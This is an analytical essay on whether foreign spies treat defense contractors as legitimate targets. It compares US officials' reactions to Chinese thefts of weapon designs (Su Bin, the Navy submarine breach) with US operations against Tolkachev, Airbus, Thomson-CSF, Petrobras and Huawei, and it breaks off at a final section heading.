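The companies that build America's weapons serve their government at least as closely as the six Russian technology firms served theirs. If such service makes a company answerable for its customer's work, American defense contractors should also be plausible targets for foreign spies. Yet American officials protest when hackers copy weapon designs from contractors, often in terms similar to their complaints about secrets stolen from steel and solar companies. The similarity can mislead, because an official can call a theft damaging or criminal without claiming that the foreign government broke a rule by attempting it.

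The Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing on September 29, 2015, is a good place to look for the difference, because senators asked the same three witnesses about stolen fighter designs, the OPM files and the agreement with China reached four days earlier.

### Stolen fighters and glass houses

Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia had seen a news article on the similarities between China's J-31 fighter and the American F-35, a stealth aircraft made by Lockheed Martin. He was struck by how quickly the Chinese had moved without the usual research, and he asked about their "competitive advantage". Deputy Secretary Work first said that Washington had told Beijing its behavior in cyberspace was "totally unacceptable", and that under a new agreement each government had promised not to steal intellectual property by hacking. He then confirmed that China had "stolen information from our defense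 contractors" and that this had "helped them develop systems."

Manchin asked why the United States did not retaliate financially. He said China's J-31 fighter was "pretty much mirroring" the F-35, and its J-20 the F-22, and that American taxpayers had paid for the originals. Work replied that officials were working on ways to penalize China, but he did not endorse the comparisons between particular aircraft. His admission therefore establishes that China stole from contractors and benefited from it, but not that any particular fighter is a copy.

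Clapper then commented on terminology, saying that what Manchin had described was espionage. He started to call it "economic" but settled on "cyber espionage". He said that Americans practiced it too and were "not bad at it", and that before anyone talked of punishing it, they might at least think about the old saying that people in glass houses shouldn't throw rocks.

Senator John McCain, the chairman, interrupted to ask whether it was "okay for them to steal our secrets that are most important", including "our fighter", because Americans live in a glass house. He called that "astounding". Clapper protested that he had not called the theft a good thing and was "just saying that both nations engage in this".

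Press accounts often attach this exchange to the OPM breach. CyberScoop's *Clapper not optimistic on China cyber deal* places the glass-houses remark directly after a passage on conventional spying "like the breach at the Office of Personnel Management". It also reports McCain's complaint as being about the theft of "our stuff", omitting his reference to the fighter. Nobody mentions OPM during the exchange in the transcript. Senator Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire raised the personnel files immediately afterward, presenting them as an addition to the weapon secrets her colleagues had been discussing.

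The mistake matters because a remark about OPM would only repeat what Clapper had been saying since June about government records. Applied to fighter designs, the remark extends the same reciprocity to military secrets that spies take from private companies. It is the clearest sign from a serving official that files are not off limits to spies just because contractors own them.

Clapper did not say that American agencies had hacked a foreign aircraft maker, and by "this" he may have meant cyber espionage in general. Showing what American agencies take from foreign arms makers therefore requires other evidence. Clapper also retreated a little under McCain's criticism, which he had not done over OPM.

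### Clapper's broken-off sentence

Only Ayotte's questions came between the glass-houses exchange and a remark by Clapper that seems to point the other way. Senator Hirono suggested that the agreement with China dealt with commercial theft, a different category from the OPM breach, and asked whether it would help. Clapper said it would if the Chinese lived up to it. He said China had promised to stop stealing data "for economic purposes" so that its commercial firms "or their defense industries" would gain an edge. He then broke off to say that the two countries had not agreed to stop spying on each other, began another sentence about "purely espionage purposes", and concluded that "there is a distinction."

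The agreement forbids hacking for intellectual property with the intent of giving competitive advantages to "companies or commercial sectors", and does not mention defense industries. If Clapper's addition is accurate, at least some thefts from contractors break a Chinese promise, so the United States has grounds to complain beyond having lost secrets to a rival.

Clapper may have misspoken. He was answering without notes, in a sentence that soon became garbled, and he had not helped to draft the agreement. When Senator Sullivan asked whether the witnesses had been consulted on its terms, Clapper said that intelligence officials would not normally shape such an agreement and that his job was to report what China did next. But he used the phrase unprompted, and he had told senators twice that morning that definitions mattered, so there is some reason to presume he meant what he said.

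He may instead have been thinking of arms makers as exporters. The words "for economic purposes" came before both halves of his description, so the advantage to defense industries would have to be economic. Arms makers compete for foreign customers. If a Chinese aircraft company used Lockheed's files to win another country's order over Lockheed, it would have gained a competitive advantage in the ordinary sense, and the 2015 text makes no exception for companies that sell weapons. Later in the hearing, Work gave Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina a compatible account, describing the agreement as covering theft for commercial advantage in, for example, "a Chinese state enterprise".

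American counterintelligence officials have thought in these terms. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) distinguishes the economic advantages Russia could gain from stolen defense-industry data, "e.g. in foreign military sales", from the security advantages. It also lists higher foreign sales among the benefits Iran gets from stolen American technology. These passages concern other countries and date from three years after the hearing, so they show that the idea was current among Clapper's colleagues but not that he had it in mind.

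The boldest interpretation, and the one a contractor would prefer, is that Clapper meant China had promised to stop hacking defense firms for weapon designs, whatever it wanted them for. Work's answer to Manchin gives this some support. When asked about fighters, Work brought up the promise on intellectual property and then discussed the contractors as though the two were related.

But this interpretation would make the phrase about intent pointless. It would also bind both governments, since each made the same promise. The United States would have agreed to stop hacking Chinese arms makers for military secrets just days before its intelligence chief told the Senate, during a discussion of fighter designs, that both countries do this. Lin (2018), in *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said*, gives the most likely reason for the wording on intent, which is that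 neither country wanted to rule out hacking to obtain intellectual property for other purposes.

*China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*, published by The Washington Post in June 2018, reports that both governments consider spying on military technology to fall outside the agreement. It quotes Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator under Obama, who distinguished espionage meant "to protect national security and conduct military operations" from the theft of intellectual property "for the benefit of companies inside your country". Daniel did not mention contractors in the quotation, and the article names no source for the Chinese view. Still, his account of the distinction has more authority than half a sentence from Clapper, because he had been responsible for this subject at the White House.

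The export interpretation fits both Clapper's wording and the agreed text, and it does not imply that he contradicted himself within a few minutes. Even if he misspoke, the text would still cover thefts meant to win arms exports. The only claim the export interpretation rules out is that contractors have blanket protection.

What remains of the promise would be very hard to enforce because it depends on what the thieves intended. A state-owned aircraft maker might receive the F-35 files to equip its own country's air force and, ten years later, offer the resulting fighter abroad. Those sales would not show that anyone had broken the promise. Investigators would need evidence of timing, like that in the 2014 indictment. For example, they might find that Lockheed's pricing was stolen shortly before a foreign government chose its next fighter. Competition between Chinese manufacturers would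 rarely help prove a violation either, because a spy who supplies one of two bidders for an air force contract is probably trying to get the air force a better aircraft.

### What the contractors lost

The case of Su Bin shows how thoroughly the motives can mix. Su owned a Chinese aviation firm called Lode-Tech. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced* says he worked from October 2008 to March 2014 with two people in China, whom it describes as military officers. Su, who knew aircraft, told them which people, companies and technologies to target. When one of them broke into a contractor's computers, he e-mailed Su lists of its files. Su chose which ones to steal and translated some of the stolen files into Chinese.

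Boeing was among the victims, and the stolen data included files on its C-17, a large military transport plane. The Register's *Chinese hacker jailed for shipping aerospace secrets home* (2016) reports that the theft also covered the F-22 and the F-35, and totaled gigabytes of data on 32 American projects. Su wrote in an e-mail that the material would let China "stand easily on the giant's shoulders". Canadian police arrested him in July 2014 on an American warrant. He pleaded guilty in March 2016, and that July a federal judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

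The case involved two kinds of customer. Su and the officers wrote reports on the value of what they had stolen and addressed them to the Second Department of the Chinese army's General Staff Headquarters. But Su also admitted that he did it for money. According to Nextgov's *Chinese businessman sentenced in military contractor hack* (2016), the conspirators meant to sell the data to Chinese state-owned companies.

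A recipient test would therefore seem to make this commercial espionage, since the intended buyers were companies. A purpose test gives a less certain answer, because it depends on whose purpose counts. Su wanted a profit, while the officers presumably wanted to help their own forces. If the state-owned companies wanted the designs to build aircraft for the Chinese military, the sale was just an unusual way of passing what China's army had stolen to China's arms industry. The doctrine is about what states do, so the officers' purpose should matter more than Su's, and the case looks more like security espionage from which Su also tried to profit.

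The court did not have to settle any of this, because Su pleaded guilty to conspiring to hack computers and to export military data in violation of the Arms Export Control Act, and neither offense depends on who profits. The plea did not include economic espionage, though reports addressed to the General Staff would have been useful evidence of a benefit to a foreign government. Pleas are negotiated, so the omission is weak evidence of how officials classified the theft. The conspiracy also could not have violated the 2015 agreement, because it ended a year and a half earlier.

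Contractors also hold information that has little to do with technology. U.S. Transportation Command moves American troops and equipment around the world, and in a crisis it can call on commercial airlines and shipping companies. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*, released in September 2014, the command's contractors suffered about 50 intrusions or similar events in the twelve months from June 1, 2012. At least 20 of these succeeded. Investigators traced all 20 to China, and the command knew of only two of them.

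In a separate case in 2010, the Chinese military took flight details, documents and passwords for encrypted e-mail from a company in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which commercial airlines make aircraft available to the armed forces. In 2012 it got into several systems aboard a commercial ship under contract to the command. The purpose looks military even though the victims were transport companies, because an American airline's flight details would be far more useful to a military planner who wants to know how American troops would reach Asia than to a Chinese airline. The ship is a harder case, because access to its systems might have allowed sabotage as well as spying, and Clapper's tolerance for the OPM breach extended only to collecting information.

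The first well-documented loss after the agreement came in January and February 2018. Hackers working for China's Ministry of State Security took 614 gigabytes of data from a company that did research for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Newport, Rhode Island. Officials did not name the company. The Washington Post reported that the files covered a secret project called Sea Dragon and plans for a supersonic antiship missile that American submarines would carry by 2020. The hackers also took sensor data, information on the cryptographic systems in submarine radio rooms, and the submarine development unit's electronic warfare library. The material was on an unclassified network, although officials said it would count as classified once combined.

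James Stavridis, a retired admiral, told the newspaper that China could learn from the sensor data how far away the Americans could detect its submarines. That knowledge is very valuable to a navy but has almost no commercial value. Because the victim was private but the data and its likely use were military, the breach is about as clean a test as real cases provide of whether Washington believed the 2015 promise protected contractors. If it did, this was an obvious occasion to invoke the promise.

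No American official in the newspaper's account did so. One would expect that silence if both governments regarded such thefts as outside their agreement, but the officials may have had other reasons for it, since they were describing an open investigation and the Trump administration wanted Beijing's help in persuading North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. The article also lists earlier Chinese thefts of designs for the F-35, two missile defense systems (the Patriot PAC-3 and THAAD) and the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship for coastal waters.

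That July the National Counterintelligence and Security Center reported that Chinese hacking continued "at lower volumes" than before the 2015 commitments. Most of the detected operations against private industry focused on cleared defense contractors, which are allowed to hold classified information, or on IT and communications firms that support government and private networks. This pattern suggests, but does not establish, that China kept its promise as Washington understood it, by leaving companies such as steelmakers alone while continuing to steal from missile makers.

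The finding is consistent with that conclusion but is only weak evidence for it. The center did not separate contractors from IT firms, whose networks carry both commercial and government traffic. It could also count only the operations that someone had detected. Admiral Rogers had told the 2015 hearing that Pentagon contracts now required companies to report break-ins. Most manufacturers of ordinary goods had no such obligation, so contractors probably made up a larger share of known cases than of all cases.

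The center's report also uses a label that can make its complaint seem larger than it is. It counts all of this hacking as economic espionage, under a definition Congress wrote into the 2015 defense authorization act. Lin pointed out that this definition covers any unauthorized taking of a trade secret and omits the intent that the agreement with China requires. A theft solely for military purposes therefore counts as economic espionage, though the agreement does not forbid it. Lin thought that complaining about things the United States also does, and that no agreement forbids, looked like "gratuitous China-bashing". This is a little unfair to the center, which had to use the definition it was given, but he is right that calling a theft economic espionage is not in itself an accusation that China broke the agreement.

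### Damage, crime and broken norms

When officials object to a theft from a contractor, they may mean that it hurt the United States, that it violated American law, or that it broke a norm that bound the other government. Only the third objection conflicts with treating contractors as legitimate targets. Clapper thought the OPM breach was damaging and a form of theft, but he still accepted it. The word "steal" alone therefore does not show that an official has a norm in mind.

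Most of the objections concern damage. Senator Carl Levin of Michigan, who chaired the committee during the Transportation Command investigation, told reporters that the break-ins "were not just commercial intrusions" because they had security implications, according to Military Times (2014). Under the usual doctrine, which officials apply to OPM, a security purpose makes spying acceptable, but Levin cited the security implications as a reason for greater alarm. The two positions are compatible because he was describing the stakes, not judging China's conduct by a rule. His Republican colleague Jim Inhofe of Oklahoma was worried about military readiness.

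McCain opened the 2015 hearing by accusing China of stealing intellectual property, pillaging "the designs of our critical weapon systems" and waging economic espionage on American companies. He listed the weapon designs separately from the economic espionage, and his main grievance was that Obama had not imposed sanctions. Manchin complained of the cost to taxpayers and also asked for retaliation. Wanting to punish a theft does not imply that the thief broke an agreement, as Clapper's call for penalties after the OPM breach had shown. In April 2018 Admiral Philip Davidson, the nominee to lead American forces in the Indo-Pacific, was also talking about a loss of military advantage when he told senators that he was concerned about hackers "exploiting technology from our defense contractors".

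The prosecutors in Su's case condemned the theft as a crime as well as for the damage it did. Carlin said that the stolen designs were "indispensable to our national defense" and that hackers would answer for their crimes "regardless of state affiliation". Eileen Decker, the U.S. attorney in Los Angeles, spoke of national security and holding criminals accountable wherever they live. Two years earlier, in the Pittsburgh case, Carlin had argued at length that China had done something no country would publicly defend. He made no such argument in his statement on Su, even though the hackers again belonged to the Chinese military and the victims were again American companies.

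The clearest complaint that China had broken a norm came in July 2021, when the Justice Department announced its charges against the Hainan state security officers. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that China was stealing "in flagrant disregard of its bilateral and multilateral commitments", and she listed aviation and defense among the hackers' targets. The bilateral commitment she meant was probably the 2015 promise.

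Monaco's statement would support protection for contractors if she had meant to condemn theft from each sector separately, but the charges suggest she didn't. According to the announcement reproduced in Flashpoint's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* (2021), much of the theft focused on information of significant economic benefit to China's "companies and commercial sectors", which is almost the wording of the 2015 agreement. The hackers' victims over seven years included dozens of companies, universities and government bodies, some of them hacked before that agreement. Monaco condemned the whole campaign, in which defense firms were one group of victims among many.

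Two other objections might belong with hers. Work told Manchin that Chinese conduct in cyberspace was unacceptable and mentioned the new agreement before he turned to contractors, but he didn't say that stealing fighter designs would violate it. *Impact of Lost Technology*, a brochure issued in about 2021 by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at cleared contractors, quotes FBI Director Christopher Wray accusing Chinese companies of stealing American intellectual property and then competing against the victims, "in effect, cheating twice over." Cheating implies a rule, but Wray was talking about companies that steal in order to compete, and the agency applied his words to contractors.

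| Who objected | Theft in question | Damage | Crime | Broken norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin, 2014 | Transportation Command contractors | Yes | No | No |
| Inhofe, 2014 | Transportation Command contractors | Yes | No | No |
| McCain, 2015 | Weapon designs | Yes | No | No |
| Manchin, 2015 | Fighter designs | Yes | No | No |
| Work, 2015 | Fighter designs | Yes | No | Arguable |
| Carlin, 2016 | Su Bin's thefts | Yes | Yes | No |
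| Decker, 2016 | Su Bin's thefts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Davidson, 2018 | Contractors' technology | Yes | No | No |
| National Counterintelligence and Security Center, 2018 | Contractors and other firms | Yes | No | No |
| Monaco, 2021 | Hainan campaign, including defense firms | No | Yes | Yes |
| DCSA, about 2021 | Cleared contractors' technology | Yes | No | Arguable |

Ten of these eleven objections concern damage and three concern crime. Only Monaco's clearly alleges a broken norm, though two others arguably do. None claims that a government breaks a promise, or a rule that the United States itself observes, when it takes a weapon design from a contractor to build better weapons or defeat American ones. The sample is small, and four of the statements came from senators, who do not speak for the executive branch, but even the senators, who were the angriest of the group, did not make that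 claim.

Much of the apparent conflict between the American reactions to the OPM breach and to stolen weapon designs is therefore a difference of tone, but one real difference remains. Hayden and Clapper volunteered that they would have taken China's personnel files. Only Clapper came close to saying the same about weapon designs, and he began to qualify his statement as soon as McCain objected.

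### Whether the defense industry counts as security

Greg Austin, then a fellow at the EastWest Institute in New York, had already offered a rule that would explain this pattern. His end-use analysis in The Diplomat, *China's Cyberespionage*, counts a country's defense industry as part of its national security sector. Stolen information that the Chinese army passes to a Chinese arms maker would then stay within that sector, even though the arms maker is a company. Austin found strong evidence that information flows this way, but no public evidence of a Chinese military office that supplied secrets to manufacturers outside the defense industry.

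He applied the same reasoning to the victims and concluded that a company supplying the American armed forces is a "legitimate target of national security espionage". On his account, Washington uses its own police and security agencies to stop such spying but would not normally ask China through diplomatic channels to end it. The later record fits his account fairly well. The government prosecuted Su and investigated the Navy breach, and officials talked mostly about the damage.

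This account is weak because Austin cites no official who placed arms makers in the security sector. The classification is his own interpretation of what officials said, and some of their statements do not fit it. Austin quotes Carlin's assurance that the United States does not take information from foreign companies to give to its own, and Carlin made no exception there for Boeing or Lockheed. The paper also appeared in May 2015, four months before the agreement with China, and the agreed text does not exempt arms makers either. If Clapper was thinking of exports when he mentioned defense industries, he understood the agreement to cover some of the companies that Austin would leave out.

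The agencies that protect contractors do not treat their secrets as purely military. DCSA's *Counterintelligence Best Practices for Cleared Industry* tells employees that the secrets in jeopardy are "the same secrets that make your company profitable", and describes a concerted effort to exploit contractors "for economic and military advantage". The brochure on lost technology warns that American and allied lives will be lost if adversaries have equal weapons, and that companies lose market share overseas when their technology is stolen. These publications are meant to persuade engineers to report suspicious e-mails, so the agencies had every reason to mention all the harm they could think of. That makes the publications poor evidence of doctrine, but they are better evidence that arms makers are businesses with competitors, which any doctrine has to accommodate.

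Austin is right to exempt arms makers that equip their own country's forces, but goes too far in exempting the whole industry. A Chinese company that uses stolen F-35 data to build fighters for the Chinese air force is doing security work. If the Chinese government steals a rival's data to help that company win a sale abroad, the theft is commercial, even if the victim, recipient and blueprint are the same. None of the eleven objections includes an allegation that China stole a particular weapon design to win a foreign order, the kind of theft from a contractor that the 2015 agreement most clearly forbids.

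## What the United States takes from foreign arms makers and technology firms

Clapper told senators that both countries engage in such theft, but he did not name an American operation to illustrate this principle of reciprocity. What American spies have actually gone after is the best evidence of which targets they consider legitimate. The public evidence is lopsided, consisting of one Cold War operation that the CIA is proud of, several that leaked or that foreign governments exposed, and some accusations.

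### A radar engineer in Moscow

Adolf Tolkachev was a senior designer at a Moscow institute that developed radar for Soviet military aircraft. Royden (2003) told his story in *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky*, an article in the CIA's journal that drew on the agency's operational files. Tolkachev first approached a CIA officer at a gas station in January 1977. Headquarters feared a KGB trap and put him off for more than a year. It relented partly because the Pentagon sent a memo in February 1978 asking for intelligence on Soviet aircraft electronics and weapons control systems, which Tolkachev had been offering.

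Tolkachev first met CIA officers on New Year's Day 1979, and by his arrest in 1985 he had given them hundreds of rolls of film and hundreds of pages of notes. The material covered fighter radars and their resistance to jamming, surface-to-air missiles, airborne missiles and a new aircraft design. The CIA gave him lists of questions, and he had to sign out secret documents from other institutes to answer them. It also agreed to pay him as much as the American president earned, with most of the money held in escrow. The Soviet Union executed him in 1986.

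The CIA passed the documents to a small group of senior civilian and military officials, and a Defense Department task force kept using them until about 1990. Military officers at a CIA seminar in May 1979 said the information had saved them "up to five years of R&D time". According to a Defense Department memo that December, his documents had made the Air Force change course entirely on a multimillion-dollar electronics package for one of its newest fighters.

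The CIA's journal attributes the best-known estimate of the savings, $2 billion in research and development, to the Air Force. Dujmovic (2016), reviewing David Hoffman's book *The Billion Dollar Spy*, dates the estimate to mid-1980 in one passage and to 1982 in another. *Verifying Tolkachev*, a recollection by Keeler, a scientist who worked with the Air Force on the documents, puts the savings at more than $1 billion in procurement. Royden gives no total for the savings but quotes a Pentagon memo crediting Tolkachev with helping to shape billions of dollars of research. All these figures come from people connected with the agencies that ran Tolkachev or used his work, so they may well be too high.

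American officials counted the sum as a benefit, which matters more here than the exact amount. Senator Manchin was indignant that China had produced a fighter so quickly without doing the usual research, but the officers at the CIA seminar were pleased about something quite similar.

Ben Fischer, a former CIA historian, has argued that Tolkachev was part of a KGB deception. Dujmovic calls the argument speculative and points out that Hoffman answered one of its few factual claims, that Tolkachev worked too far from home to go back and photograph documents at lunchtime. Even if Fischer were right and the designs were false, it would make little difference to the doctrine, because the CIA was still trying to get real ones.

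Tolkachev's case is strong evidence that American agencies consider foreign weapon designs legitimate targets. It doesn't show whether private ownership protects a design, because his institute, like the rest of the Soviet arms industry, belonged to the state. He was also a human source, so neither Obama's directive on signals intelligence nor the 2015 promise about hacking would cover a case like his.

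### Bribes and European bids

American intelligence reportedly spied on two European companies that lost large contracts to American competitors in 1994. Airbus had been negotiating a $6 billion sale of aircraft to Saudi Arabia's national airline. Raytheon, an American arms maker, beat Thomson-CSF, a French maker of military electronics, to a $1.4 billion contract for a radar system to monitor the Amazon. The British journalist Duncan Campbell described both cases in a report for the European Parliament, and in March 2000 the State Department asked James Woolsey, who had been CIA director when the companies were competing for the contracts, to answer questions from foreign reporters.

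Woolsey (2000), in *Intelligence Gathering and Democracies*, did not deny the spying but said that its subject in both cases was bribery, "not how to design wing struts". American law had long prohibited companies from bribing foreign officials, and he complained that some allies treated bribery as a normal way to win contracts. He said that the United States also spied on foreign companies to catch sanctions violations and to trace sales of goods that could help a country build weapons of mass destruction.

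Woolsey also said that the CIA passed the information to the State Department, and an ambassador or another senior official then told the government awarding the contract that Washington knew about the bribes. That government might then award the contract on merit or split it between the bidders. If an American company won, he said, it never learned that intelligence had helped. When reporters asked about technical secrets that agencies came across by chance, Woolsey could not rule out that someone in the government would use them for a government purpose, but he insisted that nobody would give them to the American company concerned.

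Published accounts disagree on whether the NSA gave its findings to American companies. The European Parliament's 2001 report on the Echelon surveillance system collected these accounts in a table. In the Saudi case, a German magazine reported that the NSA forwarded what it learned to Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, but Campbell mentioned only that it uncovered bribes. In the Brazilian case, the table cites Campbell as saying that the findings went to Raytheon. A German book says instead that President Bill Clinton complained to the Brazilian government, which fits Woolsey's description. The sources listed for a transfer to companies are press articles and Campbell's paper, so the claim is possible but poorly supported.

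American companies benefited from intelligence about bribery by foreign competitors. In The Moscow Times' *CIA Spotlights Bribery*, Woolsey refers to American corporations "who have benefited from projects being rebid" after the government acted on intelligence. George Tenet, a later CIA director, told a congressional committee in April 2000 that other agencies used evidence of bribery to see "if they can assist an American company". He added that "we play defense, we never play offense". Campbell writes in Telepolis' *COMINT Impact on International Trade* that by the end of the 1990s the administration was crediting intelligence against foreign companies with nearly $150 billion in American exports. If that figure is accurate, the benefit to exporters was substantial.

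When an ambassador exposes a rival's bribe, whether this gives the American bidder a competitive advantage depends on the baseline. The bidder gains a great deal compared with the existing competition, which the rival was about to win, but nothing compared with an honest one. Woolsey's defense relies on honest competition as the baseline, and I see no better one for bribery. That is a reasonable view of fair trade, but it is a weaker position than saying that American spying never affects who wins a contract.

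The defense that the CIA was looking for bribery does not cover everything it is said to have collected. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the French Expelled Those Five Americans*, the agency learned the financing terms of the French offer to Brazil as well as the bribes. Financing terms are not evidence of corruption, but they would be useful to a rival bidder. If the terms reached Raytheon, the American government treated Thomson-CSF in a way it would most clearly be entitled to condemn if China treated Lockheed the same way.

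The European Parliament's report rejected the bribery argument on the ground that European law was as strict as American law. That reasoning is less persuasive for 1994, because the international convention the report relied on took effect only in 1999.

Woolsey gave practical reasons to believe that the agencies did not pass foreign technology to American companies. He said that the United States already led in most fields, that analysts had more urgent work, and that it was hard to say which companies were American. In a Wall Street Journal article that month, which the mailing list Politech reproduced, he wrote that most European technology "just isn't worth our stealing". He also told members of the European Parliament that Congress "would go mad" if the agencies favored one firm. His predecessor, Robert Gates, had told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his agency would spy for the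 country but not for General Motors.

These reasons make the claim of restraint more believable, but most of them depend on American manufacturers being ahead. A country whose manufacturers are behind has a much stronger motive to steal for them, and nothing in Woolsey's argument would deter it. It is also easier in some industries to choose which firm should receive stolen information. The European Parliament's report noted that two large firms dominated the world aerospace market, and only one was American, so the choice would be obvious to an agency that wanted to help American industry.

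### Petrobras and Huawei

In September 2013 the Brazilian network TV Globo reported that the NSA had monitored the computer systems of Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, citing training documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, responded the same day. According to The Washington Times (2013), he said it was no secret that US intelligence agencies collected economic and financial intelligence, which could give early warning of a financial crisis or insight into other countries' economic policies. He said they did not "steal the trade secrets of foreign companies on behalf of" American companies, or give those companies intelligence, "to enhance their international competitiveness or increase their bottom line".

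Clapper denied only that the agencies steal trade secrets for American companies to make them more competitive or profitable. An agency could take a foreign firm's designs and give them to the Air Force without contradicting him. Obama's directive made much the same distinction four months later.

Petrobras is a weak test of Clapper's statement, because nobody outside the government knows what the NSA wanted from the company. *James Clapper's Financial War on the World*, a critical commentary by emptywheel, points out that TV Globo gave no details of what the agency collected. The network's sources suggested that the target was deep-sea drilling technology, or geological data that would help a bidder in an auction of drilling rights. The NSA might equally have wanted to forecast the oil market. If an American oil company had received the geological data, Clapper's statement would have been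 false, but there is no public evidence that one did.

The same commentary also objects that economic spying could do more harm than stealing a design if a government used it to weaken a rival's whole economy. Clapper's statement would not rule this out, since it concerns help to companies. The commentary offers no evidence that the United States has done this.

The evidence on Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, is much better. In March 2014 The New York Times and the German magazine Der Spiegel published reports, based on NSA documents from Snowden, of an operation against the company that began in 2009 and was code-named Shotgiant. ITPro's *NSA hacked into Huawei servers, according to reports* lists what the agency obtained, including source code for several products, information on 1,400 customers, and e-mail from executives, among them the founder, Ren Zhengfei.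 According to a commentary on the legal site Lawfare, the Times withheld technical details at the request of the Obama administration, which would have had little reason to ask if the documents were false.

The NSA wanted to find any links between Huawei and the Chinese army, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2014). It also wanted to use Huawei's equipment to spy on the people who bought it. In *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat*, Sanger and Perlroth (2014) quote a document in which the NSA wrote that many of its targets communicated over Huawei products and that it wanted to "gain access to networks of interest" around the world.

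Both are security purposes, but only the first depends on suspecting Huawei of anything. The second would justify breaking into any company whose products foreign officials or soldiers used, even if the company had done nothing wrong. China could use the same reasoning to justify breaking into American technology firms.

An American competitor would have had an obvious interest in Huawei's source code. IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Suspicions of China's Huawei Based Partly on NSA's Own Spy Tricks* notes that Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, accused Huawei in 2003 of copying its code. None of these accounts reports that the NSA gave Huawei's code to Cisco or any other manufacturer. Cisco may still have benefited if what the NSA learned helped keep Huawei out of the American market, but PPD-28's exception for detecting government influence would have covered that.

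Jack Goldsmith, who later wrote with Williams about the weakness of the American norm against stealing for companies, thought the disclosure that the NSA had hacked Huawei was devastating. Schneier (2014), in *NSA Hacks Huawei*, quotes him calling American assurances about that norm "self-serving hairsplitting". The disclosure does undercut any complaint that China breaks into private companies, and it came only two months before the indictment of the Chinese officers in Pittsburgh. It does not show that the United States violated its own norm. Goldsmith's stronger point is that the norm suits a country that needs intelligence from companies like Huawei but has few industries that need stolen technology.

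### China's accusations and Trump's replies

On August 1, 2025, the Cyber Security Association of China accused American intelligence agencies of hacking two Chinese military suppliers. Cao (2025) reports the accusations in *Military industrial sectors targeted by US cyberattacks*, an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, but no independent evidence supports the details. Hackers allegedly controlled a major defense company's e-mail server from July 2022 to July 2023 and took over more than 50 important devices on its network. They allegedly stole e-mails from 11 people, including senior managers, that contained design plans and core system parameters for military products. From July to November 2024, hackers allegedly exploited flaws in the electronic file systems of the second company, which worked on communications and satellite internet.

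The association, which Bloomberg's *China Says US Exploited Old Microsoft Flaw for Cyberattacks* (2025) describes as a little-known body backed by China's internet regulator, did not name either company. Risky Business' *China with the accusations again* notes that the Chinese side gave no details of the software flaw allegedly used in the first case, and that the accusation came a week after Microsoft had blamed Chinese groups for attacks on its software. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not immediately comment, according to CyberScoop's *China accuses US of exploiting Microsoft zero-day in cyberattack*. The accusation is plausible, because the CIA wanted weapon designs from Tolkachev and the executive order allows agencies to seek them, but this does not prove that either operation took place.

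Even if the facts in the Chinese complaint are wrong, it shows that the complainants object to the damage from the hacking. In Cao's account, the association says the hacking threatened research, production safety and national security, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman calls the United States hypocritical. Neither alleges that the designs went to an American company or that Washington broke the 2015 agreement. Most American officials who complain about stolen weapon designs also object to the damage.

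President Trump has twice responded to questions about Chinese hacking by saying that the United States does it too. In June 2025, a Fox News interviewer told him that China had hacked American telephone networks and was stealing intellectual property. "You don't think we do that to them?" he replied. "We do." Her question also mentioned fentanyl and COVID, so it is hard to tell which part he was answering (The Independent, *Trump leaves Maria Bartiromo speechless after suggesting US is hacking China*). In May 2026, flying home from a meeting with Xi in Beijing, he told reporters, "We spy like hell on them too." He also said that "what they do, we do too" (Nextgov, *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China*, 2026).

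Taken literally, Trump's last remark would erase the distinction, since American prosecutors accuse China of stealing for its companies. He was probably speaking loosely. He named no operation, so his words cannot confirm the Chinese accusations. But they admit reciprocity more bluntly than anything Clapper said.

### What ownership and transfer have to do with it

| Target | Ownership | What American agencies sought or took | Who is known or said to have received it | Quality of evidence |
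|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolkachev's institute | Soviet state | Radar, missile and aircraft designs | Defense Department | Strong; CIA's own account |
| Airbus | European consortium | Communications about a sale, evidence of bribes | State Department; rivals, by a disputed account | Spying largely admitted; transfer doubtful |
| Thomson-CSF | French state-controlled | Evidence of bribes, reportedly financing terms | State Department; Raytheon, by a disputed account | Spying largely admitted; transfer doubtful |
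| Petrobras | Brazilian state-controlled | Unknown | Unknown | Leaked documents, few details |
| Huawei | Private | Source code, e-mail, customer data | NSA | Strong; leaked NSA documents |
| Two Chinese military suppliers | Not disclosed | Design plans and system parameters | Unknown | Accusation only |

American agencies have targeted an aircraft maker, an oil company and a telecommunications firm, all of which had ordinary customers. These cases suggest that commercial status does not protect a firm from American espionage.

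There is little evidence about privately owned targets. Huawei is the only clearly private company in the table, and no well-documented case involves American spies stealing a weapon design from a privately owned arms maker. The case for treating such a company as a legitimate target therefore rests on combining the theft of weapon designs from a Soviet institute with the theft of source code from Huawei. The inference is still a good one, because PPD-28 expressly allowed agencies to take private trade secrets for national security, and it would be odd if they could take a private firm's router code but not its missile plans.

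The cases also contain no proven transfer of stolen secrets to an American company for commercial gain. This is some evidence that none occurred, especially for Huawei, because the journalists who had Snowden's documents would have been eager to publish one. It is far from conclusive, since an official could pass a tip to an executive without writing anything down. Tenet conceded in 2000 that no law prohibited the agencies from gathering competitive intelligence, but he saw no need for one because they did not do it. The restraint in most of these cases was therefore a matter of policy, not law.

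American companies build American weapons, so the Pentagon can use a stolen design only if it eventually tells some of them what to build differently. The rule for American agencies therefore cannot simply be that they may take anything from anyone as long as they do not pass it on to companies.

### When stolen designs help American arms firms

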